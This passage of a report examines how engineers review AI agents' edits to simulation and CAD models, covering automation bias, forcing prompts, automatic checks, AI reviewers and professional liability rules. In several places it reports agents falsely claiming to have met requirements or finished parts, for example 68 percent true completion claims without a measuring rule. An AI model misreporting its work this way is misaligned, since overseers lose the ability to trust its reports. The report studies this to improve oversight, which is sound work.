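Each figure in the first column comes from only 23 judgments, and the formats used different tasks, so the ranking is uncertain. The participants' reasons are more informative. When they accepted a wrong result, they often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable".

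This is a particular danger with technical models because an agent normally follows the same steps whether the model is right or wrong. It defines the geometry, assigns a material, applies the loads and runs the solver. A flowchart of those steps looks the same whether the load is 3,000 or 4,500 newtons.

### A faster review that caught no more errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added requirements and assumptions to the full trace and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four results with this interface and four with the plain trace. Half of the results were wrong.

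The study reports its findings as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. For two separate groups of measurements, it is

g = (1 − 3/(4n − 9)) × (M₁ − M₀)/s,

where M₁ and M₀ are the averages with the new and old interfaces, s is the standard deviation within the groups and n is the total number of measurements. The first factor corrects a tendency to overestimate differences in small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

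Participants who correctly identified a wrong result took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. There were 26 such judgments, with a standard deviation of about 62 seconds. Hedges' g is therefore 0.97 × (230 − 271)/62, or about −0.65. This is a medium-sized reduction in time, but the 95 percent interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the true effect could be zero.

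Accuracy rose from 73 to 77 percent (g = 0.18), which is only two more correct judgments out of 48 (37 instead of 35). The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with each interface, so the new design apparently didn't help them catch more errors. The two extra correct judgments came from participants no longer rejecting right results.

The new interface made participants more confident when they accepted a wrong result. Their average confidence in these cases was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the old interface (g = 0.85, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88).

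The green ticks may be partly to blame. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the interface showed a tick. A display for technical models should show a tick only if separate software has measured the property, and otherwise leave the box empty.

Listing assumptions still seems worthwhile. Participants in the second study praised the lists, and some used them to find errors. *AI Watchdog* (2026) also cites a study in which people were better at checking a data analysis when the system divided it into goals and assumptions that they could edit. The same paper describes five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong AI answers only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. An explanation of a single changed number can meet that condition, but a page of reasoning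 about queues may take longer to check than calculating the queue would.

### Writing an estimate before seeing the result

A reviewer who writes down an expected result in advance can compare the agent's result with it. At the station that can serve 10 jobs an hour, for example, demand rose by 10 percent, and the agent applied the rise to a figure that already included it. Before opening the model, the reviewer writes, "8 jobs an hour plus 10 percent is 8.8, which leaves room for 1.2, so a job should take about 1/1.2 hours, or 50 minutes." The reviewer can then compare the 50 minutes with the model's result of just over three hours.

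The estimate doesn't need to be very accurate. A reviewer who remembered the new demand as 9 would expect an hour, and one who remembered it as 9.2 would expect an hour and a quarter. Both would still question a result of three hours, but some estimates would not reveal the error.

| Estimate written in advance | Agent's result | Exposes the error? |
|---|---|---|
| "Jobs will take longer" | They do | No |
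| "Arrivals will rise by 10 percent" | They rise from 8.8 to 9.68 | No |
| "The station will be busy about 88 percent of the time" | 97 percent | Probably |
| "A job will take about 50 minutes" | Just over 3 hours | Yes |

An estimate also has to start from a fact outside the model. A reviewer who opened the model first, saw 8.8 and added 10 percent would repeat the agent's mistake and predict three hours. For the same reason, the agent's own prediction doesn't help.

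Most simulations are too complex to solve in one line, but reviewers can often estimate one quantity. In a static model of the pump bracket, the forces at the supports must balance the load. The supports should carry 3,000 newtons, which is the true load of 2,000 times the safety factor of 1.5, but in the agent's model they carry 4,500. This check works for even a complicated bracket, as long as the reviewer gets the true load from the pump's documentation and not from the model.

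### The experiment on making people think first

Researchers have tested a similar idea: making people think about a question before they can follow a machine's answer. Psychologists call such designs cognitive forcing functions. Doctors used some of them, such as checklists and a deliberate pause before a diagnosis, before *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to advice from AI.

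In one study, 199 online workers saw pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a similar-tasting one that had little. A simulated AI suggested answers, but it picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer before they saw it, wait 30 seconds for it or click a button to request it.

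| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing designs made people follow wrong suggestions less often, but people who saw a wrong suggestion still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three forcing designs gave similar results, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a simple pause.

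Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the forcing designs seem to have made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right. The averages imply that about 67 percent chose correctly in those cases, compared with 72 percent of people who saw the suggestion immediately. If people remained as accurate as before both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, but it was wrong only 5 percent of the time, forcing would lower overall accuracy from about 69 to 65 percent. The measured difference may be due to chance, and a missed error in a technical model usually does more harm than an unnecessary objection. Still, the results suggest that forcing is most useful where errors are common or serious.

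Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale) but not more mentally demanding, and their ratings of trust and preference were only slightly lower. Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so how much experts like a review screen is a poor guide to whether it works.

People who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more. When the AI was wrong, their score on the strictest measure, which required both the right ingredient and the best replacement, rose from 2 to 11 percent. Other people's scores rose from 3 to 6 percent, which could be chance. Engineers may enjoy demanding thinking more than the average online worker, but they may not enjoy it after dozens of approvals in a week.

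### Newer tests

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested prompts for reviewers on tasks closer to an agent's work. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI system's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans had a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving their verdict, one group had to pick a step and identify an assumption behind it. Another had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it failed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "proceed".

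People who identified an assumption accepted the fewest flawed plans, and people who answered the what-if question accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically reliable, but neither differed reliably from the group with no prompt. The prompts didn't noticeably increase the effort people reported. Participants considered the what-if question more helpful, although it worked less well.

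A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, contradicts this. In that analysis, the assumption prompt cut the odds of a correct verdict by more than half compared with no prompt. People also judged the flawed plans more accurately than the sound ones, although the unadjusted figures show the opposite. A reversed sign in the adjusted analysis would explain both contradictions. If so, the assumption prompt worked better than the unadjusted figures suggest. Until someone resolves this, the study is weak evidence for any of the prompts.

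Forcing designs do not always help. *AI Watchdog* describes an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. None of three forcing designs reduced the influence of biased AI recommendations. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles that language models play in decisions, notes that forcing made automation bias worse in some studies.

### Reasons for approval and choices between readings

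A review screen can also prompt the expert for a reason. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking reviewers questions such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" at important moments. They also propose that reviewers write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, which would leave a record for later audits. They don't test either proposal.

Reviewers can answer a general question with a vague statement such as "the model looks consistent". It is more useful to ask them for a specific fact that could turn out to be wrong. For the demand edit, the screen could show the question "How many jobs an hour does the factory receive now, and where does that number come from?" A reviewer who looks up the latest orders will find 8.8 and see that the model uses 9.68. For the bracket, the question could be what holds the part in place. The reviewer would have to answer "two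 bolts" while looking at a model in which a whole face is fixed. The software should not suggest an answer, because the reviewer could accept it without thinking.

Alternatively, the agent can offer two readings of the instruction and make the person who gave it choose:

- The current figure of 8.8 jobs an hour already includes the 10 percent rise. Leave it unchanged.
- The current figure does not include the rise. Change it to 9.68.

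An engineer asked to approve 9.68 can easily say yes, but choosing between two readings requires thinking about what the current figure means. Asking for a choice would also have settled whether the L-shaped bracket was 40 or 48 mm deep.

However, the agent has to think of the second reading. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira suggest telling agents to list the ambiguities in a request before they build anything, but haven't tested this. A fixed rule may be more dependable in some cases. For example, software could offer these two readings whenever an instruction describes a relative change, such as "double" or "raise by 10 percent". Such a rule would not have helped with the oil's compressibility, which the request didn't mention.

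### When friction becomes a box to tick

Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewers need friction because people handle routine decisions by habit and don't easily switch to careful thought mid-task. On this view, a smooth interface encourages approval without thought, and an interruption gives reviewers a chance to notice what they are approving. The meal experiment partly supports this, since when the AI was wrong, people who had to pause or answer first were right more than three times as often.

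The case against friction is that people get used to it. Claude Code's permission prompts and the "Verify" labels in Skitka's experiment both added friction, but neither stopped most of the errors. *Automated Assembly Instruction Generation from CAD Models Using Grounded Large Language Models* (2026) describes a tool that won't export a document until the reviewer has resolved every required warning, but a reviewer in a hurry could resolve them all without looking at the part.

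Both arguments can be right, because they apply to different kinds of friction. A click on "resolved" doesn't show whether the reviewer looked, but the software or a colleague can check a specific answer against the model, such as an estimate of 50 minutes or a statement that two bolts hold the bracket. Giving such answers should also be harder to turn into a habit, because the right answer changes with each edit.

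Writing an estimate need not take long. If a half-hour review catches half of the wrong edits and the estimate adds one minute, the catch rate has to rise only from 50 to about 52 percent for the reviewer to catch as many errors per hour as before. The same minute would make a two-minute check of a minor edit 50 percent longer, so it makes sense to ask for estimates only when an edit could do real damage.

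A team can test its prompts by using them on a random half of edits, then comparing how often reviewers catch seeded errors and raise false alarms with and without the prompts. The team can also look for signs that a reviewer is no longer using the prompts to think, such as writing "checked" as the reason for every approval or estimating that a job will take between zero and ten hours. When a prompt offers two interpretations, the software can randomize their order. Reviewers who read both should pick the top one about half the time, so a reviewer who picks it nine times out of ten is probably just clicking.

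## Checks that do not depend on the reviewer's attention

Software runs the same check on the thousandth edit as on the first, while people get tired of prompts. For example, Anthropic's command classifier blocked dangerous commands at a steady rate while the human testers got worse. Automatic checks are limited by the information they have to compare the model with. The table starts with the checks that need the least information.

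| Check | What it needs besides the model | Example of an error it can catch | Example of an error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model builds and runs | Nothing | A missing connection that halts the line | A mean time entered as a rate |
| It obeys general laws | Rules such as conservation of mass, consistent units or Little's law | An operator who is busy at a stopped station | A demand increase applied twice |
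| It matches earlier results | The old model, and a list of what should stay the same | An unrequested cut in waiting space | A mistake that was already in the old model |
| It meets measured requirements | An exact specification | A hole that stops short | Anything the specification leaves out |
| It agrees with a reference model | A second model that someone built independently | A wrong route that changes the throughput | A mistake that both models share |

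### Checks on the model alone

Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira tested three of these checks on factory models. Their build-and-run check builds the model, runs it briefly and rejects it if there is an error or the parts stop moving. It caught none of the agents' 30 silent errors, partly because a silent error is by definition one in a model that runs. But it also rejected nothing else in the 216 attempts that used it.

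The researchers then wrote eight checks on how a model behaves. For example, parts must reach the exit, none may appear or vanish on the way, and no operator may be busy at a station that has stopped. They also planted 45 defects in correct models to see which ones each method would catch.

| | Agents' silent errors caught (of 30) | Valid models wrongly flagged (of 207) | Planted defects caught (of 45) |
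|---|---|---|---|
| Build-and-run check | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Eight behavioural checks | 16 | 21 | 11 |
| Comparison with a reference model | – | – | 32 |

The last row is blank for the agents' models because the comparison with a reference model decided which of them counted as wrong.

The behavioural checks caught 16 errors, but this result overstates their effectiveness because the researchers wrote them after seeing how the agents had failed. The check for operators at stopped stations caught 15 of the 16 and raised no false alarms. The other seven checks caught the remaining error by luck and raised all 21 false alarms.

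That lucky catch and most of the false alarms came from the check against Little's law, which describes long-run averages. In a short run with a long queue, many parts are still waiting when the simulation stops. The average leaves out their full waiting times, so a correct model can fail the check. A longer run should prevent most of these false alarms.

A narrow check for a known mistake therefore worked much better than general laws. Agents often repeat their mistakes, so a team that finds one should write a check for it. For mistakes nobody has seen yet, the rate for planted defects (11 of 45) is probably a better guide than the rate for silent errors (16 of 30).

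Checks on units have similar limits. Software that tracks units can flag a formula that adds minutes to metres. But it won't catch an agent misreading 4.3 minutes as 4.3 hours, because the agent has still entered a time where the model needs one.

### Checks against earlier results

After every change to the simulator's code, SimuLean's developers run 43 small reference models and check that the statistics match stored results from earlier runs to within one part in a million.

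An engineering team could do the same with its own models. Suppose an agent has added a second machine beside the slowest one in the line of four. The team deletes the new machine from a copy of the edited model and runs the copy with the same random numbers as the original. The results should match the original's, but they probably won't if the agent also cut the waiting space.

This check detects changes, whether or not they are mistakes. If the old model had a wrong processing time, the check will flag the correction.

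### Measuring the part before claiming it is finished

Rodrigues and colleagues tested a rule that CAD agents must measure a part before they can report it as done. Their software runs each version of the agent's code and returns the part's overall size, its volume, its centre of mass and the position, radius and length of every hole or shaft. It doesn't repeat the target values or indicate whether the part is correct, so the agent itself has to compare the measurements with the specification. If the agent changes the code and claims completion in the same message, the software rejects the claim until the agent has received measurements of the new version.

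With this rule, silent failures fell from 22 of 156 attempts (14.1 percent) to five (3.2 percent). The number of correct parts rose from 100 to 121, and in 30 attempts the agent never claimed to have finished.

Rodrigues and colleagues credit this improvement to the rule and not just to the measurements. Agents that received the same measurements but could claim completion for code they had not yet measured left 14 silent failures, compared with five under the rule.

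The evidence for this is suggestive but not conclusive, because a difference of 14 to 5 could still be chance (p = 0.056). One of the four language models also did slightly better without the rule, and for two of them the comparison was run three months after the main test. The rule's effect on completion claims in general is much clearer, since 96 percent were true with the rule and 68 percent without it. But many of the false claims were apparently about parts that weren't valid solids, which a reviewer would notice anyway.

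The researchers also tried a separate AI checker that used the same language model as the agent that wrote the code. This arrangement left four silent failures, about as few as the rule did. But it produced only 96 correct parts and held back 11 of them, so the rule, which is simpler, gave better results.

Checks on requirements can catch only what somebody thought to measure. Rodrigues and colleagues found this with their own grader, which at first did not check the depth of holes. They added checks on depth, hole positions and other properties, then regraded 519 attempts. Eighteen verdicts changed from pass to fail, and none changed from fail to pass. The original grader had missed 17 of the 48 silent failures in that collection, about a third, even though the researchers were specifically looking for silent failures.

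### Running every check before release

A check also has to run to catch an error. In *Structure Before Intelligence*, Acharya, Al Amin and Qin (2026) tested a program that controls which results of a scientific calculation people may use. They planted faults in two small workflows, one that summarised a published table and one that simulated an epidemic.

With only the required checks, the program released 120 results, of which 37 were wrong. When it also ran every optional check, it released 119 and none were wrong, at a little over twice the cost. The program could also block only the results that depended on a fault, which let more correct results through than stopping everything.

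The same team designed the faults and the checks, so the zero shows what happens when the checks cover the faults that occur, but not whether a team's checks will cover the faults in its real work.

The program also asked a language model to approve each release. Three models took turns in this role and approved all 846 results they received, including 44 wrong ones each. As Acharya and colleagues acknowledge, this is not a fair test of AI review, because the models received only results that had passed the earlier checks, and their instructions were to approve such results.

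### Tested tools in place of new code

Reviewers don't have to catch errors that the agent can't make. For their climate analyses, Zhou and colleagues also gave the language models 24 tools that experts had already tested. The language models chose the tools and their settings, and the tools handled details such as unit conversion. On the first attempt, 137 of 168 analyses were right, compared with 9 of 168 when the language models wrote their own scripts.

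Eight analyses, all from a small model called o4-mini, were wrong without any warning. In one task, the model read "1985–1989" as two years instead of five. A reviewer can find this kind of error much more easily in a short list of settings than in hundreds of lines of code.

The comparison somewhat favours the tools, because the researchers had used them to make the reference that every answer had to match. Tools can also go out of date. If a new version of the climate model changes how it stores its output, an old tool may keep running and give wrong results.

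### How a second model exposed an error in the first

The most informative check compares a model with another built independently. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira used it on the robotised welding workshop, which makes joints for the foundations of offshore wind turbines. The workshop is meant to finish the joints for one foundation structure every five working days, and the experts' published model gave 4.84.

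An agent wrote a Python model of the workshop from a written specification three separate times. The three models gave times between 5.11 and 5.14 days, about 6 percent longer than the published model. Because all three agreed, a single slip by one agent could not explain the difference.

The researchers therefore went through the published model stage by stage. They found that while workers fitted short pipes to a joint, the model reserved a crane in the wrong part of the building. With the right crane, the corrected model gave 4.98 days. Agents then built nine new models from a corrected specification, three in Python and six in SimuLean, and all nine agreed with the corrected model to within 1 percent.

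The correction matters because the workshop has almost no slack. It seems to meet its weekly target with a little time to spare at 4.84 days, but it met the target in only about half of the simulated runs at about five days.

The agents' models were not fully independent of the published model, because the researchers had written the specification from it. The first three Python models therefore contained the same wrong crane rule. They still happened to give a different answer, and people had to find out why, including one who had helped build the published model. The models later agreed partly because the researchers had adjusted two other rules in the specification to match the published model.

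A model can also match a published figure by accident. Before the correction, the SimuLean models closest to the published figure came from agents that had simplified some of the workshop's rules.

A team comparing two random simulations has to decide how close their results must be. In their benchmark, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira ran each model 100 times and calculated a 90 percent confidence interval for the difference between them. For throughput, the whole interval had to lie between −5 and +5 percent of the reference value. An interval from −4 to −2 percent passes. An interval from −7 to +1 percent fails because the difference could be larger than 5 percent, even though it could also be zero. A test that only checked for a significant difference would wrongly fail the first model and pass the second. It would also pass almost any model if the team ran it too few times.

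Even this comparison missed 13 of the 45 planted defects, probably because those defects changed the measured results too little. Such defects may be harmless for the current question but could matter if someone later uses the model for another purpose.

Building a second model to check the first used to be hard to justify. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira estimate that a simulation engineer would need about two weeks to build and debug a model of the workshop. An agent wrote each of the first Python models in about 14 minutes for about $2, so the main burden is now the time people spend explaining any disagreement between models.

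### AI systems as reviewers

Another AI system can review an edit without getting tired. Three studies from 2026 tested related skills, but none directly tested reviewing an agent's edits.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the authors had reported all their measures.

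Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments per paper to catch about seven planted errors. Some of the other comments may have pointed out real problems, but a reviewer would have to read them all to find out.

In *BEAMS*, Metcalf and Schoenberg (2026) gave language models seven tests, each containing a stock-and-flow simulation with known errors. In a tool designed for discussing simulations, the language models correctly explained all the errors in 71 to 100 percent of the tests. In a tool designed for building simulations, the same language models passed only 0 to 43 percent of the error-fixing tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100 percent in the first tool and zero in the second.

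Seven tests is a very small sample, and stronger language models have since appeared. Still, the gap suggests using an AI reviewer to point out errors and reviewing any repair it makes as a new edit. Metcalf and Schoenberg suggest passing the explanations to the tool that makes the repairs.

A reviewer also has to judge whether a flaw matters. Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIS*, tested this with a simulator that compares four designs for a computer system and recommends the fastest. They put a flaw in the simulator and found pairs of cases in which it recommended the same design. That design was still the best in one case but not in the other, so a reviewer who always accepts the recommendation gets half of the cases right.

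GPT-6 Astra chose the right design in 95 percent of cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 86 percent. The other 11 language models scored between 49 and 67 percent. In about a quarter of the answers that correctly identified the flaw, the model still chose the wrong design. Even the two best models sometimes rejected a good recommendation because of a flaw that made no difference.

Hwang and colleagues also told some models to inspect the simulator's code before answering. With this instruction, GPT-5.6 Sol chose correctly in 59 of the 87 cases where the recommendation was wrong, up from 34, but in only 60 of the 87 cases where it was right, down from 76. The instruction made the model much more likely to reject recommendations but only slightly better at telling good ones from bad ones.

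Asking a model to review its own choice also had mixed effects. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 wrong choices and replaced 10 right ones with wrong ones. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the counts were 17 and 15.

### Why a second AI can repeat the mistake

When an engineer writes "demand has doubled", neither the first AI nor a second one reading the same sentence and the same model can tell whether the figure in the model already includes the increase. Both have to guess, and language models tend to guess alike, as they did in all nine SimuLean attempts at this task.

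Studies of multiple-choice questions have measured how often language models make the same errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites a comparison in which two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. If each question has four options, chance would give about 33 percent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the figure was 87 percent for legal questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more when the models are more accurate or come from the same developer, so agreement between models may become less informative as they improve.

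A simple calculation shows how much agreement is worth. Suppose each of two agents is wrong with probability p, and s is the share of one agent's errors that the other repeats. If they always make the same mistake when both are wrong, the probability that an answer they agree on is wrong is

ps / [1 − 2p(1 − s)].

The table uses p = 0.10, so a single agent's answer is wrong 10 percent of the time.

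| Share of errors the second agent repeats (s) | Chance that an agreed answer is wrong |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 1.2% |
| 50% | 5.6% |
| 80% | 8.3% |
| 100% | 10% |

In the SimuLean task where the operator takes a break, 15 of 18 attempts made the same mistake, so s was about 80 percent. Agreement between two such agents is hardly more reassuring than one agent's answer.

A second AI is more useful for raising objections than for confirming an answer. Litvak found that running the same language model three times uncovered no more planted errors, but combining different models raised the total from 71 to 91. *When Does a Second Model Help?* found that two reviews by the same model overlapped by 52 percent, while reviews by different models overlapped by 37 to 46 percent.

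In the Colombian test, by contrast, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84 percent of the time, and the best single model was right 90.5 percent of the time. At least one of the 15 was right on over 98 percent of the questions, but the majority outvoted many of those correct answers. A team that uses several AI reviewers should look into an objection from any one of them, even if the others approve, although this will produce more false alarms.

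The second AI should also get different information from the first where possible. For example, it could read the edited model without the instruction and report that 9.68 jobs arrive per hour. The engineer who knows the factory could then compare that number with the real demand. Alternatively, the second AI could receive the latest orders and check the figure itself. Neither method has been tested directly, but both add a fact that the first agent didn't have.

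### What a passed check leaves for the expert

Effective automatic checks leave the errors that most need an expert. SimuLean's behavioural checks cut the share of wrong models from about 13 percent to 7 percent, leaving 14 silent errors among 200 models that had passed. All 14 models were internally consistent but represented the wrong problem, like the nine that doubled the demand again. The reviewer still had to compare each model with the specification and the real factory.

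These checks also depend on experts to decide which properties a part must have, how closely two simulations must agree and which results an edit should leave unchanged. When two models disagree, experts have to find out which one is wrong, or whether both are.

A passed check can make the expert do this work less carefully. Developers who supervise programming agents sometimes treat passing tests as proof that the code is right, and engineers may treat a green tick the same way. If a check catches a share a of the errors and the reviewer then catches a share c′ of the rest, the share that gets through is

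(1 − a)(1 − c′).

Without the check, a reviewer who catches a share c of the errors lets 1 − c through. The next table assumes that c is 50 percent and uses the share of SimuLean's planted defects that each check caught. It also assumes that the errors a check misses are as easy for the reviewer to find as the ones it catches.

| Check | Errors the check catches (a) | The check does harm if the reviewer's catch rate falls below |
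|---|---|---|
| Build and run | 9% | 45% |
| Eight behavioural checks | 24% | 34% |
| Comparison with a reference model | 71% | – |

The reference model catches more than half of the errors, so it would help even if the reviewer stopped looking. The build-and-run check catches so few that its benefit would disappear if the reviewer became slightly less careful. No experiment has measured how much seeing a green tick changes an engineer's catch rate, but a team could measure this by planting errors in its edits and showing the tick on a random half of those edits.

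The screen may help the expert more if it states which checks were done and which were not. "Verified" suggests that the whole model is right. The same result could be reported as "The model ran, and no parts were lost. The demand of 9.68 jobs an hour has not been checked."

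## Who answers for an approved edit

Licensed engineers in the United States sign and seal many drawings and calculations before anyone builds from them. The seal makes the engineer answerable for the work, even if someone else prepared it. An engineer can lose their licence for sealing work they did not direct, a practice called plan stamping.

Engineering work was being approved in the names of people who had not reviewed it long before AI. The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) publishes rulings on cases about unnamed engineers. NSPE's *Equipment Design Certification* cites a 1964 case from a state health department. While a district engineer was away, an assistant reviewed plans that the district engineer had never seen and signed the district engineer's name. The board ruled that the assistant should have signed only their own name.

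Government licensing boards, unlike NSPE, can take away a licence. *Engineering Board Suspends Licenses After Finding Improper Use of Professional Seal* (Gilbert, 2026) reports that the US Virgin Islands board suspended two engineers for six months because a seal was used on land surveys that the seal's holder had not reviewed or supervised.

### A careful report and a careless design

NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* (Case 24-2) applies these rules to AI. An environmental engineer had to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and draw up changes to the groundwater infrastructure at the same site. The mentor who used to review the engineer's drafts had just retired, so the engineer used AI to draft both.

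The engineer checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching for copied phrases. The plans came from a drafting tool that was new to the market and that the engineer had never used. The engineer adjusted some elements to suit the site but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client was mostly satisfied with the report but found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features required by local regulations.

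The board ruled that the thorough check had kept the report under the engineer's direction and control. It still criticised the engineer for uploading the client's private information without permission and for leaving out technical citations. The board found it unethical that the engineer failed to maintain responsible charge of the plans, but did not consider using AI for them unethical in itself. The engineer had no duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it, though the board favoured doing so when AI plays a large part.

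A model law that NSPE cites defines responsible charge as "direct control and personal supervision" of engineering work. NSPE adds that the engineer must be actively involved from conception to completion. Reviewing finished documents without having been involved in their development is not enough. An expert who first sees an agent's model when the results are ready for release therefore doesn't meet the definition, however carefully they check it. The board compares AI to an engineering intern, whose supervisor should set the constraints, challenge the recommendations and accept the work only after understanding it.

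This definition is hard to reconcile with the ruling on the report, which the engineer also checked after the AI wrote it. In both tasks, the engineer supplied the client's information and adjusted the draft. The main difference was how well the engineer checked the result, so the board seems to give a thorough check more weight in practice than its definition suggests.

The board also treated the missed errors as a sign of insufficient diligence. Missed errors are weaker evidence of this than they seem, because even attentive reviewers miss about half the errors in a spreadsheet. The cursory review would have been just as inadequate if the plans had been correct.

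### The earlier ruling on computer-aided drafting

In 1990, the same board considered computer-aided drafting in NSPE's *Use Of Cadd System*. The board began with an earlier case about the chief engineer of a large firm, who sealed plans without checking them in detail because he trusted his staff. It had called this unethical and had read "direction and control" so strictly that an engineer would have had to do every task personally. Many engineers objected that the profession did not work that way.

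The more lenient 1990 ruling allowed engineers to seal plans prepared by others, with or without a computer, as long as they directed the work and checked it "in some detail". The board warned that an engineer might accept a computer's solution without understanding it, simply because the system had worked well before.

A detailed check of a finished drawing probably covers more of the important decisions when people made those decisions themselves and used the computer mainly to draw. An agent may also choose the supports, the element type and the assumptions. Some of these choices, like the compressibility default in the reservoir model, don't appear anywhere in the finished documents.

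State boards still differ on how much involvement they expect from engineers. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors treats AI like any other software and tells engineers to review its output for completeness and accuracy (*Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees*, 2024). The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors is stricter. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) require engineers to oversee the work in progress, control all input data and be able to reproduce the output without AI.

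An engineer can be capable of reproducing a model without rebuilding it each time, which could take two weeks for a model like the welding workshop. But one who has lost the skill through lack of practice would no longer meet the North Carolina standard.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act also places duties on the companies that make AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text with the 2026 amendments, requires the maker of a system that the Act classifies as high-risk to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The maker must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias. A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with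 the necessary competence, training and authority.

Making overseers aware of automation bias is a weak safeguard. Teaching students in Skitka's research about the bias helped only somewhat, and an on-screen warning could likewise raise overseers' awareness but barely change the share of errors they catch.

The requirement that people can oversee the system effectively is more demanding. A test with seeded errors would give direct evidence of whether they can, but Article 14 doesn't require one or set a minimum catch rate. Technical standards could specify these details. However, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the expected standards for high-risk systems has appeared, and it covers quality management.

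Companies don't have to comply with Article 14 yet. Under the 2026 amendments, it will apply to a list of sensitive uses, including critical infrastructure, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. One reason for the postponement was that the standards were late.

### Which technical models it could cover

Article 14 will probably not apply to most agents that edit models in a design office, because it covers only high-risk AI systems. For regulated products, an AI system is high-risk only if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. An agent that edits a model of a bracket is not a component of the bracket, even if its error could make the bracket fail.

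The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) clarified that a safety component is one meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as user assistance, automation or performance optimisation doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published before the final amendments, classifies AI by what its failure could cause, even if the AI has another purpose. For example, AI that helps a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently is a safety component if its failure could cause an explosion or produce carbon monoxide, even though its purpose is only to save energy. AI that only plans when to heat the house is not a safety component.

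Article 14 could apply to an AI system that adjusts a gas boiler's built-in combustion simulation while the boiler is running. It probably would not apply to the same AI on a designer's computer, helping to choose the shape of the burner. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to cars and aircraft because they come under their own safety laws.

For critical infrastructure, the law firm Cuatrecasas reads the draft guidelines as covering AI that directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, but not AI that only informs or optimises. A model that determines when to close a valve to keep a water main from bursting could therefore fall under Article 14, while a model that helps planners compare new pipe routes probably would not.

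### When the reviewer takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, people often blame the nearest human, even if that person had little control over the system. Like a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, that person absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room showed whether the system had sent power to open a valve, but not whether the valve was open. When the light went out, the operators believed the valve had closed, but it had stuck open. An agent's report that it "fixed" a support can mislead an engineer in the same way if the report shows only that a command ran.

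In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and found that people mostly can't do the oversight required of them. He also found that the policies make flawed algorithms seem acceptable, because officials and vendors can point to the human who makes the final decision. Green proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works.

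Green wrote about government decisions, but the argument also applies to engineering firms. Suppose a manager gives a reviewer 40 edits a day, each with a stress plot and an "accept" button. If an edited part breaks, the firm can show that the reviewer approved the edit. The firm may then discipline the reviewer without changing the review screen, the workload or the agent.

Legal rules could make this worse if they judge only the reviewer's conduct. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that how closely an overseer followed the instructions will matter if an AI system causes harm. A vendor can easily write instructions to "verify all results", even if the product makes them impossible to follow.

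### A reason to refuse

The best reply to this criticism is that personal liability gives someone a reason to refuse bad work and some authority to do so. NSPE's *Responsible Charge and Sealing Drawings* (Case 20-2) gives an example. A public agency had decided how to repair its underground pipes and paid a firm to draw the plans, then asked the firm's engineer to seal them. The engineer objected that the firm had made no engineering decisions, and NSPE's ethics board agreed that sealing the plans would be unethical.

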